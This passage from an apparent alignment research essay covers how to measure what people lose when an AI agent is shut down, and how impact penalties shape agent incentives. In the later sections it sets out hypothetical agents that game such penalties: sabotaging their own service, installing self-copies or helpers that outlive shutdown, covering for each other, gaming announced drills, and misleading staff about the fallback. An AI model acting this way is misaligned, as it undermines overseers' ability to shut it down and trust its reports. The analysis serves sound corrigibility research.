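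Investors seem to have expected more serious losses. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the shares of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did around 9% worse during the ban than those of less exposed firms. But share prices depend on profits expected over many years, so the gap may partly reflect fears of a longer ban or stricter rules. It also covers only losses to the firms' owners, not to their customers or staff.

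### Outages lasting a few hours

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors rely on ChatGPT. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6% during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to SMU, Cheng's university in Singapore. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found a similar drop of 5.6% in trading by private investors.

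These figures show that people use the AI, but not how much they lose without it. Someone who skips a bad trade because the chatbot is down, for example, is better off. Anyone studying activity therefore also has to work out what it is worth.

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and compared it with records from Ethereum, a public blockchain. These records show when traders release new trading programs and what those programs do. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing a new program fell to 67% of its normal level. It was still at 66% two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs that were already running kept trading as usual.

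Someone who watched only the trades would have concluded that the outage did no harm. Counting new programs for a single day would have missed both the later drop and the recovery. A clinic could make the same mistakes. If its agent writes the monthly staff rota, a mid-month outage might have no visible effect until the next rota is due.

### Removing one model or the whole technology

An overseer usually wants to know the cost of removing one agent while others remain available. In June 2026, a US export control directive suspended access to Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had been using Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who had never used it but used Opus 4.8, a weaker Anthropic model.

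Before the suspension, 82.3% of the first group's *pull requests* (proposed changes to a project's code) listed Fable 5 as the model used. During the suspension, 74.6% listed Opus 4.8. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests accepted within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). The developers opened slightly more pull requests per day during the suspension than before Fable 5 came out (5.0 against 4.8).

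By this measure, the shutdown cost of Fable 5 was close to zero, even if these developers would have lost a great deal without any AI. The measure is rough, though. Projects had accepted 92.7% of the group's pull requests before Fable 5 existed, so a better model had little room to raise the share. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% had been accepted by their own authors, which shows that the authors considered the work finished but not that it was good. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days before the suspension, too little time for anyone to come to depend on it.

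The result also depends on Opus 4.8 being an acceptable substitute, which it wouldn't have been if a flaw in all of Anthropic's models had caused the suspension.

### How people perform once the AI is gone

Studies of unaided performance come closer to measuring the fallback loss. In the best-known field study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to spot adenomas during colonoscopies. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided procedures in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided procedures in the three months after.

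All of this 6-point drop is a fallback loss only if the rate would have stayed at 28.4% without the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that it would have, including that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection and that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. If the change in patients would have lowered the rate to 25% anyway, for example, only 2.6 points of the drop would be due to the AI.

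In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) removed a similar AI on purpose for their study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

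| Doctors' experience | Before the AI | With the AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors' detection rate in the last phase overstates how much of their improvement they kept, because those with low rates happened to perform few procedures in that phase. Judged by the group's rate, they kept more than half of the improvement, but that rate would have been 35.8% even if every doctor had gone back to their own rate from before the AI. Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors and found no significant change in either group.

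The Norwegian and Polish results differ, but their confidence intervals overlap. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, and the Polish interval from a fall of 10.5 points to a fall of 1.6. A true fall of between 2 and 5 points would fit both, although the studies counted slightly different kinds of growth. Neither study had a group of doctors who never used the AI. This matters most for the less experienced doctors, who might have improved over the same period through practice alone.

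*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports randomized experiments in which participants practised fractions with or without an AI, then tried three problems alone. In the first experiment, those who had used the AI solved 57% of the problems, compared with 74% for those who had not. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants with the AI could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment corrected for this by testing everyone before practice. The gap shrank to 6 points (71% compared with 77%), meaning that much of the apparent loss in unaided performance had come from the lack of a baseline test.

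How people use the AI seems to matter. Participants who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without the AI. Participants chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain the gap. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with a similar result. High-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI later did worse on their own than students who never had it, and a version designed to work as a tutor avoided most of this harm.

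The fallback loss can be negative, as at the clinic whose agent taught the clerks better methods. *Generative AI at Work* describes an AI that gave 5,172 customer support workers suggested replies and raised their productivity by 15% on average. *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that during outages, these workers still outperformed colleagues who had never used the AI. It had learned from successful conversations, and the workers apparently remembered what it suggested.

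All these studies measure skill, which is only one part of V_off. A clinic whose clerks scored perfectly on such a test could still be unable to operate after a shutdown if nobody could read its records.

### What people would accept to give it up

Economists can put a single price on many kinds of loss by asking people how much money would make up for them. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) developed this approach for digital goods. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) applied it to AI chatbots by asking American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

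The researchers then fitted a curve for the chance that someone accepts an offer of p dollars:

P(accept p) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p)).

The median price, e^(−α/β), is the offer that half of the users would accept. The mean is the area under the refusal curve, 1 − P(accept p), from $0 to $500.

| Survey | Median price for one month | Mean price for one month |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $3.39 | $98.00 |
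| March 2026 | $11.48 | $124.50 |

Multiplying the 2026 mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives about $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the estimate had reached $183 billion by July 2026, although the value to each user had fallen slightly since March.

The mean is more than ten times the median because most users would hardly miss the AI while a few depend on it heavily. The method is least accurate for those few. In the March 2026 survey, 12% of respondents refused even $500, and the calculation counts each of them at $500. If they would have wanted $2,000 on average, the mean would rise by 0.12 × $1,500 = $180, to about $305.

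A price of this kind estimates V_on − V_off for one month without any AI, but it doesn't separate the benefit from the fallback loss. Someone who has forgotten how to write a report without AI might ask for the same sum as someone whose AI does work that nobody else could do. The price of giving up one tool could also be much lower than the price of giving up all of them. People who used several tools did not value access significantly more than people who used one, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest this may be because the tools can easily replace each other.

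Respondents also have to imagine a month without AI, which is hard for people who use it constantly. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to go without chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. The participants often underestimated how long tasks would take. They postponed some work, accepted lower quality in the rest, and felt at a disadvantage because people around them still used AI. If everyone lost AI at once, this disadvantage would disappear, but each person would also have to wait for colleagues and suppliers who had slowed down. Adding up individual prices can therefore overstate or understate the cost of a shutdown that affects everyone.

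### A trial at twenty clinics

A planned trial could measure all three values. Suppose a health service tests an agent at 20 clinics (the figures here are invented):

1. Before deployment, it records how many patient requests each clinic handles correctly per day.
2. It picks ten clinics by lot to receive the agent. The other ten go without it for the whole trial.
3. Every three months, it switches the agent off for one week without warning. These weeks are *fallback drills*.
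4. After a year, it removes the agent for 16 weeks and tracks how quickly the clinics recover.

The results after a year are:

| Requests handled correctly per day | Clinics with the agent | Clinics without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 82 | 80 |
| After a year, in a normal week | 95 | 84 |
| After a year, in a drill week | 72 | – |

The clinics without the agent improved by 4, perhaps because of a new phone system. The other clinics would probably have improved by 4 too without the agent, so V_never for them is 82 + 4 = 86. V_on is 95 and V_off is 72. This gives a benefit of 9, a fallback loss of 14 and a shutdown cost of 23. Without the comparison group, the health service would have compared 72 with the original 82 and put the fallback loss at only 10.

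One bad week doesn't show how long the loss would last, which is why the trial ends with a longer removal. With five working days a week, and assuming that V_never stays at 86, the recovery might look like this:

| Weeks after removal | Handled correctly per day | Shortfall from 86 | Total shortfall over 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 74 | 12 | 240 |
| 5–8 | 79 | 7 | 140 |
| 9–12 | 83 | 3 | 60 |
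| 13–16 | 86 | 0 | 0 |

The fallback loss over the 16 weeks is 440 requests per clinic. If the health service had assumed the drill week's loss of 14 a day would continue, it would have predicted 1,120.

The health service also has to decide what staff may use while the agent is off. To measure the cost of removing only this agent, it should let staff at both groups of clinics use any rival product that would still be available and trustworthy after a real shutdown. To measure the cost of losing the whole technology, it should forbid all AI at both groups. The two measurements could differ as widely as the results from Italy and the Fable 5 suspension.

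Twenty clinics are enough to detect a large loss but not a small one. If the change over the year varies between clinics with a standard deviation of 6, the 95% confidence interval for the fallback loss runs from about 8 to 20. The health service would need around 140 clinics in each group to reliably detect a loss of 2.

### What the trial could miss

A year may be too short to show the full loss of skill. In the earlier model of fading skill, a clerk who follows the agent's advice on 80% of decisions loses about 7% of their skill in ten weeks but half of it in the long run, so a ten-week trial would miss most of the damage. Running the trial for longer is difficult because the clinics in the comparison group will want the agent too. Comparing the groups will also miss any harm that affects both equally, such as the closure of the college that trains clerks.

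Rare emergencies are even harder to catch. Four drills a year at ten clinics add up to 40 weeks without the agent. If each clinic has to trace a contaminated batch of medicine about once in ten years, there is a 93% chance that no clinic will have to do so during a drill. The health service could stage emergencies with made-up patients, but only ones that someone has thought of.

Drills also mean worse service for patients. On each drill day, a clinic handles 23 fewer requests correctly. This comes to 460 a year, about a fifth of what the agent adds. In surgery or on a power grid, a similar drop in performance could be unacceptable. A safer test is to have staff work through copies of old cases without the agent, although this leaves out the pressure of a real shutdown. Volunteers may also choose to be tested at convenient times. One of the heavy users in Oh and colleagues' study would not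 have taken part if a coding assignment had fallen during its four days.

Practising without the agent helps staff keep their skills, so clinics that hold drills will probably have a smaller fallback loss than clinics that don't. That is a good reason to hold drills everywhere, but it means the trial's result won't apply to clinics without them. The health service could check this by giving the agent to a few more clinics and leaving it on there until the end of the year.

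An agent that knows a drill is coming can prepare for it. It might spend the week before clearing the backlog and printing a summary of every patient's record. Suppose the clinics correctly handle 80 requests a day in drills the agent expects and 72 in drills it doesn't. A health service that held only expected drills would put the fallback loss at 6 instead of 14. The preparation is worth having if the agent keeps it up all year, but not if it stops after the drill. Someone outside the clinics should choose the dates at random and keep them out of any calendar or email account the agent can read. All ten clinics should start each drill at the same moment, because an agent that serves all of them could treat a drill at one clinic as a warning for the rest.

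## Whether the penalty stops useful work

The obvious objection to penalizing an agent for its shutdown cost is that this mostly penalizes it for being useful. A clinic would suffer badly without electricity, but that is no reason to give it a worse power supply. Whether the objection holds depends on how heavy the penalty is and whether it covers the whole shutdown cost or only the fallback loss.

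### What the agent maximizes

Suppose the designers have got the task reward exactly right, so that it equals V_on. Subtracting λ times the shutdown cost gives the agent a score of

V_on − λ(V_on − V_off) = (1 − λ)V_on + λV_off.

When λ is below 1, the score is a weighted average of how people fare with the agent (V_on) and how they would fare after a shutdown (V_off). If λ is 0.25, for example, one point of V_on counts as much as three points of V_off.

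When λ is exactly 1, V_on drops out. The agent's objective then depends only on the world after its removal, so good service counts only if some of the benefit would last beyond that point.

When λ is above 1, the agent raises its score by making its own service worse. At a λ of 1.5, the score is 1.5V_off − 0.5V_on, so each point the agent takes off V_on adds half a point to the score. If the penalty can't go below zero, the agent stops when its service is no better than the fallback. In case D, where the agent catches dangerous drug combinations, it would then let the patients' welfare fall from 500 to 100.

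An agent with no penalty would maximize the same weighted average if it expected the overseer to shut it down immediately with probability λ, whatever it did. This suggests setting λ to the real chance of a shutdown. If there is a 5% chance that the clinic will have to remove the agent, a λ of 0.05 makes the agent weigh the two futures as the clinic would. People then lose nothing on average, so the objection about usefulness applies only to the extent that λ exceeds the real chance.

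However, such a small λ gives little protection. Suppose the agent can choose between case A, where the clerks are gone and only it can read the records, and case B, where the clerks and readable records remain. V_on is 130 in both cases, but V_off is 38 lower in A, so the agent chooses B. If driving out the clerks raised V_on by slightly more than 2, the agent would choose A instead. With λ at 0.5, V_on would have to rise by more than 38.

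A heavier penalty can also magnify mistakes in the task reward. Suppose needless follow-up appointments leave people 20 worse off, but the reward overvalues appointments and so drops by only 5. Without a penalty, the agent avoids them. But the appointments also reduce the shutdown cost by 20, because people would lose less by shutting down an agent that wastes their time. With λ at 0.5, the penalty shrinks by 10, so the agent's score rises by 5 and it books the appointments. A penalty on the fallback loss wouldn't cause this, because the appointments don't affect V_off.

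### Scoring the clinic cases

The table compares the two penalties. If the clinic had never used an agent, the score would be 100.

| Case | No penalty | Shutdown cost, λ = 0.5 | Shutdown cost, λ = 1 | Fallback loss, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clerks gone, records unreadable | 130 | 95 | 60 | 90 |
| B: clerks and records kept | 130 | 114 | 98 | 128 |
| C: clerks taught | 130 | 125 | 120 | 130 |
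| D: very large benefit, fallback intact | 500 | 300 | 100 | 500 |

A penalty on the whole shutdown cost can work reasonably well. When λ is between about 0.43 and 0.94, A scores below 100 and the other three cases score above it. But when λ is 1, B scores slightly worse than having no agent, and D scores no better. The agent would choose to teach the clerks rather than catch dangerous drug combinations, even though patients would be 370 better off with the drug checks while the agent was running.

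The penalty on the fallback loss is much easier to set. It makes A worse than having no agent once λ is above 0.75, while B stays worthwhile until λ reaches 15. C and D lose nothing at any value of λ.

Even a moderately weighted penalty on the shutdown cost changes how the agent spends its time. Suppose an hour of answering questions about medicines raises V_on by 3 and leaves V_off unchanged, while an hour of teaching the clerks to answer them raises both by 2. Answering adds 3(1 − λ) to the score and teaching adds 2, so the agent switches to teaching once λ is above one third. The agent gets full credit for anything that would remain after it is shut down, such as a skill or a written guide, but only 1 − λ of the credit for service that would stop.

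Sometimes this is what people would want. In case D, the agent could write a simple program that flags the most dangerous drug combinations and that the clinic could run itself. If patients would then be at 350 after a shutdown, the score with λ at 0.5 would rise from 300 to 425, and the owner would lose much less by switching the agent off.

But the agent could also get this credit by leaving behind a program that is really a second agent. Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), the post that first proposed AUP, left open whether an impact measure should require an agent's ongoing operations to stop when the agent does. A penalty on the shutdown cost could count a program towards V_off only if the clinic's staff can understand it and switch it off separately.

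More seriously, the penalty draws help away from the people with the fewest alternatives. Suppose the agent has time for only one of two patients. One can't speak and would use the agent to communicate, which is worth 10 but ends when the agent does. The other would get a lasting benefit of 6 from an exercise plan. With λ at 0.5, helping the first patient earns 5 and helping the second earns 6, so the agent neglects the patient who would miss it more. This is a strong reason not to penalize the whole shutdown cost. If the penalty applied to the fallback loss instead, the agent would help the patient who can't speak.

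However, that penalty does not make the overseer in case D less reluctant to press the button. The owner would still lose 400 by pressing it, and once V_off has reached V_never, the agent has no reason to reduce this loss by building a better fallback.

### Shah's objection to attainable utility preservation

Researchers have had a similar argument about impact measures in general. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thinks it is hard for an impact measure to be at once objective (not dependent on human values), safe (able to prevent every catastrophe) and useful (still letting the AI do useful things). An online discussion that Turner started, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* (2019), includes Shah's prediction that usefulness would conflict strongly with the other two.

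Turner listed requirements for a good impact measure. For instance, it should work for any goal in any environment, not depend on human values, give the agent no reason to offset its own results, and let people know in advance how much impact to expect. Shah described a deliberately useless measure that meets almost all of the requirements, a fixed penalty of 2 for doing anything at all. If the task is worth at most 1 and doing nothing is worth 0, the agent never acts. Shah wanted the list to also require that the agent be able to do things.

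Turner pointed out that the fixed penalty fails the requirement that a measure rest on a clear and natural concept. Shah replied that naturalness is a matter of taste, and said that penalizing every action seemed more natural than penalizing gains in ability as well as losses, as AUP does.

The 2018 version of AUP uses the impact of one tiny action, such as making a single paperclip, as its unit of impact. To keep the agent from inflating this unit, it effectively forbids any action the agent expects to enlarge it. Shah thought this would rule out about half of all actions, and Turner accepted the point. Shah also doubted that an AUP agent could safely design a robot to care for elderly people.

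Turner's main reply was that nobody had yet named a goal that AUP makes impossible to achieve. AUP rules out some ways of achieving a goal, but that matters less if other ways remain. Turner also warned against treating "I don't see how to do this" as proof that it can't be done, especially for a method that one person had developed in two months.

The later SafeLife experiments partly support this reply. Turner and colleagues found that AUP added only "modest overhead", although nobody in SafeLife relies on an agent's continued service. Turner's own *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* (2019) includes the possibility that low-impact agents are much harder to make useful.

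Shah's robot example shows how a penalty on the shutdown cost differs from AUP. An agent that designed the robot would earn full credit because people would keep the design after a shutdown, while an agent that cared for elderly people itself would earn only a fraction 1 − λ of the credit. Shah also objected that an AI penalized for any change in what *people* can attain would never help them do anything. Penalties on the shutdown cost and the fallback loss avoid this problem because they don't penalize the agent for raising V_off.

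Both penalties also lack objectivity, since V_on, V_off and V_never all depend on what is good for people. In the 2019 discussion, Krakovna argued that a measure can depend on human values as long as it is easier to design than a full account of them. Krakovna worried more about measures that respond mainly to things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules. Such a measure can't distinguish small impacts from large ones, so it would penalize harmless actions along with dangerous ones.

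Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Turner quotes, questioned whether low impact is the right aim. People want AI to help with large tasks, such as improving institutions and negotiating agreements. Christiano feared a future where people must rely on AI "to get anywhere at all" and can no longer choose their direction, and he asked why that future should involve more impact than the help people want. The fallback loss partly addresses this concern, because helpful reforms and growing reliance might change the world equally, but only the reliance would leave people worse off without the AI.

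### Ways to soften the penalty

A designer could exempt a small amount of loss from the penalty. With an allowance of 5 on the fallback loss, the agent in case B incurs no penalty for leaving the clerks slightly out of practice, while the agent in case A still incurs a penalty on 35 of its loss of 40.

An allowance also reduces the penalty caused by measurement errors. Suppose estimates of the fallback loss have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. Because the penalty ignores negative losses, overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out. With λ at 1, an agent that has done no damage receives an average penalty of about 2, and would refuse any task worth less than that if refusing carried no penalty. An allowance of 5 reduces the average penalty to about 0.4.

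Allowances work less well when they cover the whole shutdown cost. If the first 50 were exempt, an agent whose service was worth only 5 could do 45 of damage without penalty. Wei Dai raised a related objection to AUP in the 2019 discussion. AUP aims to prevent catastrophes and may allow lesser harms, so Dai thought an AI with no other protection would be unsafe for ordinary jobs such as inventing a better widget. An allowance on the fallback loss has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since twenty agents at one clinic could each use up an allowance of 5.

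Another approach is to compare the agent with its next-best substitute and penalize only the extra shutdown cost. For each product, the designer would calculate what the clinic would lose if it had to manage without either. Suppose a rival record-keeping agent has a V_on of 125 and a V_off of 98, so its shutdown cost is 27. Case A's shutdown cost of 70 exceeds that by 43, and case B's exceeds it by 5. In case D, a rival with a V_on of 480 and a V_off of 100 would have a shutdown cost of 380, so the designer would penalize only 20 of the agent's shutdown cost.

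This comparison doesn't require V_never, which will be hard to estimate once nearly every clinic uses an agent. But it is less strict when the rival also makes itself costly to shut down. If the rival also drove out the clerks and left the clinic at 60, its shutdown cost would be 65, and the agent in case A would be penalized for only 5.

The designer could also replace the penalty with a constraint, but Krakovna and colleagues explain that this can be too rigid. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable can't make an omelette, however much people want one, because it would have to break eggs. A limit of 50 on the shutdown cost would rule out the agent in case D, however many lives it saved. A minimum for V_off, as in the caution condition, avoids this problem. If the minimum is 95, cases B, C and D all meet it, and further improvements to the service count in full.

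The table shows the scores with λ at 1 for every penalty.

| Design | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the whole shutdown cost | 60 | 98 | 120 | 100 |
| Penalty on shutdown cost above 50 | 110 | 130 | 130 | 150 |
| Penalty on fallback loss above 5 | 95 | 130 | 130 | 500 |
| Penalty on shutdown cost above the rival's | 87 | 125 | 130 | 480 |
| V_off must be at least 95 | Forbidden | 130 | 130 | 500 |

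A minimum for V_off gives the agent no reason to prefer C to B, because teaching the clerks adds nothing to its score once the clinic is above the minimum. Adding a penalty of 0.05 times the shutdown cost would fix this with little downside. C would then score 129.5 and B 128.4, while D would still score 480.

These designs make the owner in case D less reluctant to shut the agent down only if the agent responds by raising V_off. The clinic can also raise V_off itself by paying for a better fallback. Suppose it employs a pharmacist who could catch the worst drug combinations by hand. This lowers V_on from 500 to 490 but raises V_off from 100 to 180, so the shutdown cost falls from 400 to 310. If p is the chance of a shutdown, the pharmacist is worth paying for when 80p > 10(1 − p), or when p is above 1/9.

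An agent penalized for the fallback loss wouldn't hire the pharmacist, because V_off already equals V_never. The owner would decide whether to hire, or a regulator would if the owner ignored the patients' share of the risk. Below one in nine, the pharmacist costs more than the protection is worth on average, though a cautious clinic might still pay to avoid the worst outcome.

### The work that suffers most

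If a share s of the agent's benefit would survive a shutdown, a penalty on the whole shutdown cost gives the agent credit for a share

1 − λ(1 − s)

of that benefit. With λ at 0.5, an agent that balances a power grid gets credit for only half of its benefit, because s is 0. In case C, two thirds of the benefit would survive, so the agent gets credit for 83% of it. An agent that has finished designing a vaccine gets full credit. The penalty is therefore hardest on work such as monitoring, emergency response and daily care, where people need the agent to keep going.

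The penalty also applies to long projects until they are finished. Suppose an agent is a month away from completing a vaccine worth 200, and nobody else could use its notes. The shutdown cost then includes the whole 200, and with λ at 0.5 the penalty is 100. If the agent wrote notes that would let other researchers recover 150 of the value, the penalty would drop to 25. This gives the agent a good reason to keep clear notes, but an agent that could choose its projects would also tend to choose short ones.

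A penalty on the fallback loss mainly affects work that is useful only if people give up their old way of doing things. Suppose a hospital can afford a much better agent only by closing its paper archive and dismissing the archivists. People are at 100 now, would be at 160 with the agent, and would fall to 60 after a shutdown. The fallback loss is 40, so the plan scores 120 with λ at 1 and 80 with λ at 2. With λ at 2, the agent would refuse a change the hospital might reasonably want, unless the designer had exempted losses that people knowingly accept.

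### Whether developers would use it

A company that sells an agent by subscription can charge at most what the customer would lose by cancelling. Suppose the three values leave out the fee, and one point of welfare is worth one unit of money to the clinic. A clinic that already uses the agent would then pay up to 70 to keep it in case A, 32 in case B and 10 in case C. The agent's benefit is 30 in all three cases, but the company could charge seven times as much in case A, where the agent drove out the clerks, as in case C, where it taught them. A penalty on the whole shutdown cost would push the agent to reduce the amount the company can charge, so few companies would adopt the penalty voluntarily.

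A penalty on the fallback loss fits better with their interests. Before it buys anything, the clinic would pay no more than the benefit, which is 30 in cases A, B and C and 400 in case D. If the clinic foresees that it will end up in case A, it knows that the company could later raise the price to 70, so it may refuse to buy or demand protection first. A company could win such customers by showing that they would remain free to stop using its agent, and in case D it would give up no revenue by doing so.

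This works only if customers think several years ahead and have evidence. A company's statement about how it trained its agent would be hard to check, but a health service could set a maximum fallback loss in its contracts and measure the loss with unannounced drills. A single clinic or a private user couldn't easily do this.

Competition makes voluntary adoption of the penalty harder. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* warns that competitive pressure leads developers to cut corners on safety measures, especially ones that need extra computing, programming or training time. Starting with a heavy penalty and relaxing it slowly would make training take longer. If an AI is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, a single developer that relaxes the penalty too far or abandons it could cause one even if all the others are careful.

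With ordinary commercial agents, a company that abandoned the penalty would mainly harm its own customers, but it could still drive out more careful rivals. If it expected to charge 70 a year once its customers couldn't leave, it could give the agent away for the first year. A company whose customers would never pay more than 32 would struggle to match that offer. A regulator could remove this advantage by setting the same maximum fallback loss for every seller.

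## Unwanted behaviour the penalty could cause

An agent may lower its penalty in ways that don't help people cope without the agent. For example, when λ exceeds 1, it may worsen its own service. Penalizing the fallback loss avoids this problem but leaves several others.

### Replacements that outlive the agent

In case A, the clerks have left, only the agent can read the clinic's records, and V_off is 60. Suppose the agent could eliminate the fallback loss either by rehiring clerks and making the records readable, which would reduce its task reward by 10, or by installing a copy of itself that starts whenever someone switches off the original, which would reduce it by only 1. With the copy running, V_off would be 125 and the measured fallback loss would be zero, so the agent would install the copy because that reduces its reward less.

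Then the clinic discovers that the agent is leaking patient files, which lowers V_on from 130 to 80. The copy has the same flaw, so switching off only the original lowers the value to people from 80 to 75, and the leak continues. Switching off both would leave that value at 60, the same as shutdown would have left it before the agent changed the fallback.

Stuart Armstrong describes a similar way around AUP in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. A robot gets its reward by reaching a blue button, and its penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red one. The short route to the blue button passes right beside the red button. With γ at 0.9, the robot's ability to reach the red button is worth 0.9⁸ = 0.43 at the start, eight steps away, and 0.9 from one step away, so the short route raises the penalty by up to 0.47. If the penalty is heavy enough, the robot takes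 the long way round. But it can also build a second robot and send that one down the short route. The second robot's trip doesn't raise the penalty, because the penalty still measures how quickly the first robot could reach the red button, and the first robot hasn't moved.

This works only if the first robot gives up control of the second. If the first robot could still order the second onto the red button, its ability to get the button pressed would rise, and so would the penalty. This is a bad result for anyone worried about shutdown, because the penalty favours helpers that take no orders from the agent that people know how to stop.

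The baseline determines how much the penalty restricts the helper. With a stepwise baseline, an agent that builds a helper and then does nothing gets no further penalty, whatever the helper does. Building the helper can also go unpenalized. In Armstrong's example, the first robot programs the helper to wait for two turns, so that switching it on doesn't change how quickly the first robot could reach the red button. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the penalty still restricts the helper somewhat. It can pass beside the red button but can't roll over it, because that would change what the first robot can expect to achieve.

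Armstrong thinks this loophole damages AUP much more than relative reachability. AUP is meant to stop an agent from gaining power, and the agent can get around that by building a helper. Relative reachability is meant to keep many states within the agent's reach, which the agent must still do after building a helper. The agent may not need a helper at all. A robot that disables its own steering can walk straight past the red button because the robot can no longer turn towards it.

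A penalty on the fallback loss is harder to escape in this way. It depends on how people would fare after a shutdown rather than on what the agent could do, and it still applies if the agent goes idle, because it compares the clinic with one that never had the agent. It fails, however, if V_off includes the work of the agent's copy. The best fix is to calculate V_off with everything the agent has built also switched off, which matches Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown. The copy then adds nothing to V_off, so the agent has to make the records readable and bring clerks back to escape the penalty.

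Armstrong compares a helper that can only roll straight ahead with a boulder that someone has pushed in the same direction. Neither can turn towards the red button, so it is hard to define "agent" in a way that covers the helper but not the boulder. Excluding everything the agent has made would go too far, because it would also exclude the clinic's new appointment forms. A workable rule might exclude the agent's creations unless staff understand them and can switch them off separately.

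A designer can also penalize an agent for creating helpers. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) subtracts a penalty for creating any agent that doesn't accept correction or that might create others that don't, and makes the penalty larger than anything the first agent could gain by doing so. Hudson leaves open which actions create agents, but suggests counting the training of a neural network on a goal that resists correction as a first approximation. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives every helper the same five ranked objectives as its creator. Nayebi also proves that if an attacker overwrites those objectives, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever misbehave, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

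*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) argues, more optimistically, that advanced agents of its proposed design would probably have their own reasons to avoid building helpers that nobody can stop.

### Two agents that cover for each other

Even if every agent at the clinic obeys shutdown orders and has its own penalty, the clinic may be unable to cope with losing them all at once. Suppose it has a booking agent and a records agent, and each can take over the other's work. People lose nothing if one is removed, but they lose 50 if both are, because the clerks have gone. If the designer calculates each agent's penalty by assuming that only that agent is removed, both penalties are zero.

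One alternative is to penalize each agent for the full loss from removing both. Another is to split that loss between them using the *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory. Each agent's share is the average loss that its removal adds across every possible order of removing the agents one at a time. Removing the booking agent adds 0 if it goes first and 50 if it goes second, so its share is (0 + 50)/2 = 25. The records agent's share is also 25.

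| Rule | Booking agent | Records agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one agent at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge each for joint removal | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Shapley value | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Charging each agent the full loss from joint removal can deter worthwhile work that Shapley value would allow. Suppose the clerks would leave only if both agents agreed to take over their work, and agreeing would earn each agent a task reward of 40. With λ at 1, charging each agent the full loss of 50 gives it a score of 40 − 50 = −10, so both refuse, even though their combined benefit of 80 would exceed the loss. Under Shapley value, each agent is charged 25 and scores 15, so both agree.

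Now suppose the clerks have already gone, and either agent could eliminate the whole loss by training new ones, which would lower its task reward by 30. An agent penalized for joint removal reduces its penalty by 50 if it does this, so the training is worthwhile, though each agent would rather the other did it. An agent penalized by Shapley value reduces its penalty by only 25, so neither trains anyone. For a clinic that mainly fears being trapped, the joint penalty seems the better choice, because its typical failure is that agents turn down useful work.

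Under the Shapley value, an agent can also reduce its share of a loss by copying itself. If the records agent starts eight copies, ten interchangeable agents share the loss of 50, and the original's share drops from 25 to 5. The designer should therefore treat an agent and its copies as one agent.

Counting each agent separately can also overstate the loss. If neither agent could work without the other, removing one or both would cause the same loss of 50. The separate penalties would add up to 100, while penalties based on the Shapley value would again be 25 each.

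With twenty agents, there are more than a million possible groups to remove, too many to test. The clinic can focus on the groups it might have to remove together, such as all the agents built on one underlying model.

### Changing what people believe or want

If the clinic estimates V_off by asking its staff how they would manage without the agent, the agent can lower its penalty by making them overconfident. Suppose the true V_off in case A is 60, but the agent has convinced everyone that it is 95. When the leak lowers V_on to 80, the owner switches the agent off, expecting people to gain 15, but they lose 20. The penalty therefore rewards the agent for understating how much people need it. When the owner acts on this lie, it can be just as harmful as exaggerating that need, which is the usual worry in discussions of shutdown.

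Nayebi's truthfulness objective would rule out lies about the clerks but still allow selective truths, such as telling the owner that the clerks passed a test last year without mentioning that most have since left. Unannounced drills are a better defence because they show what staff can do, not just what they believe.

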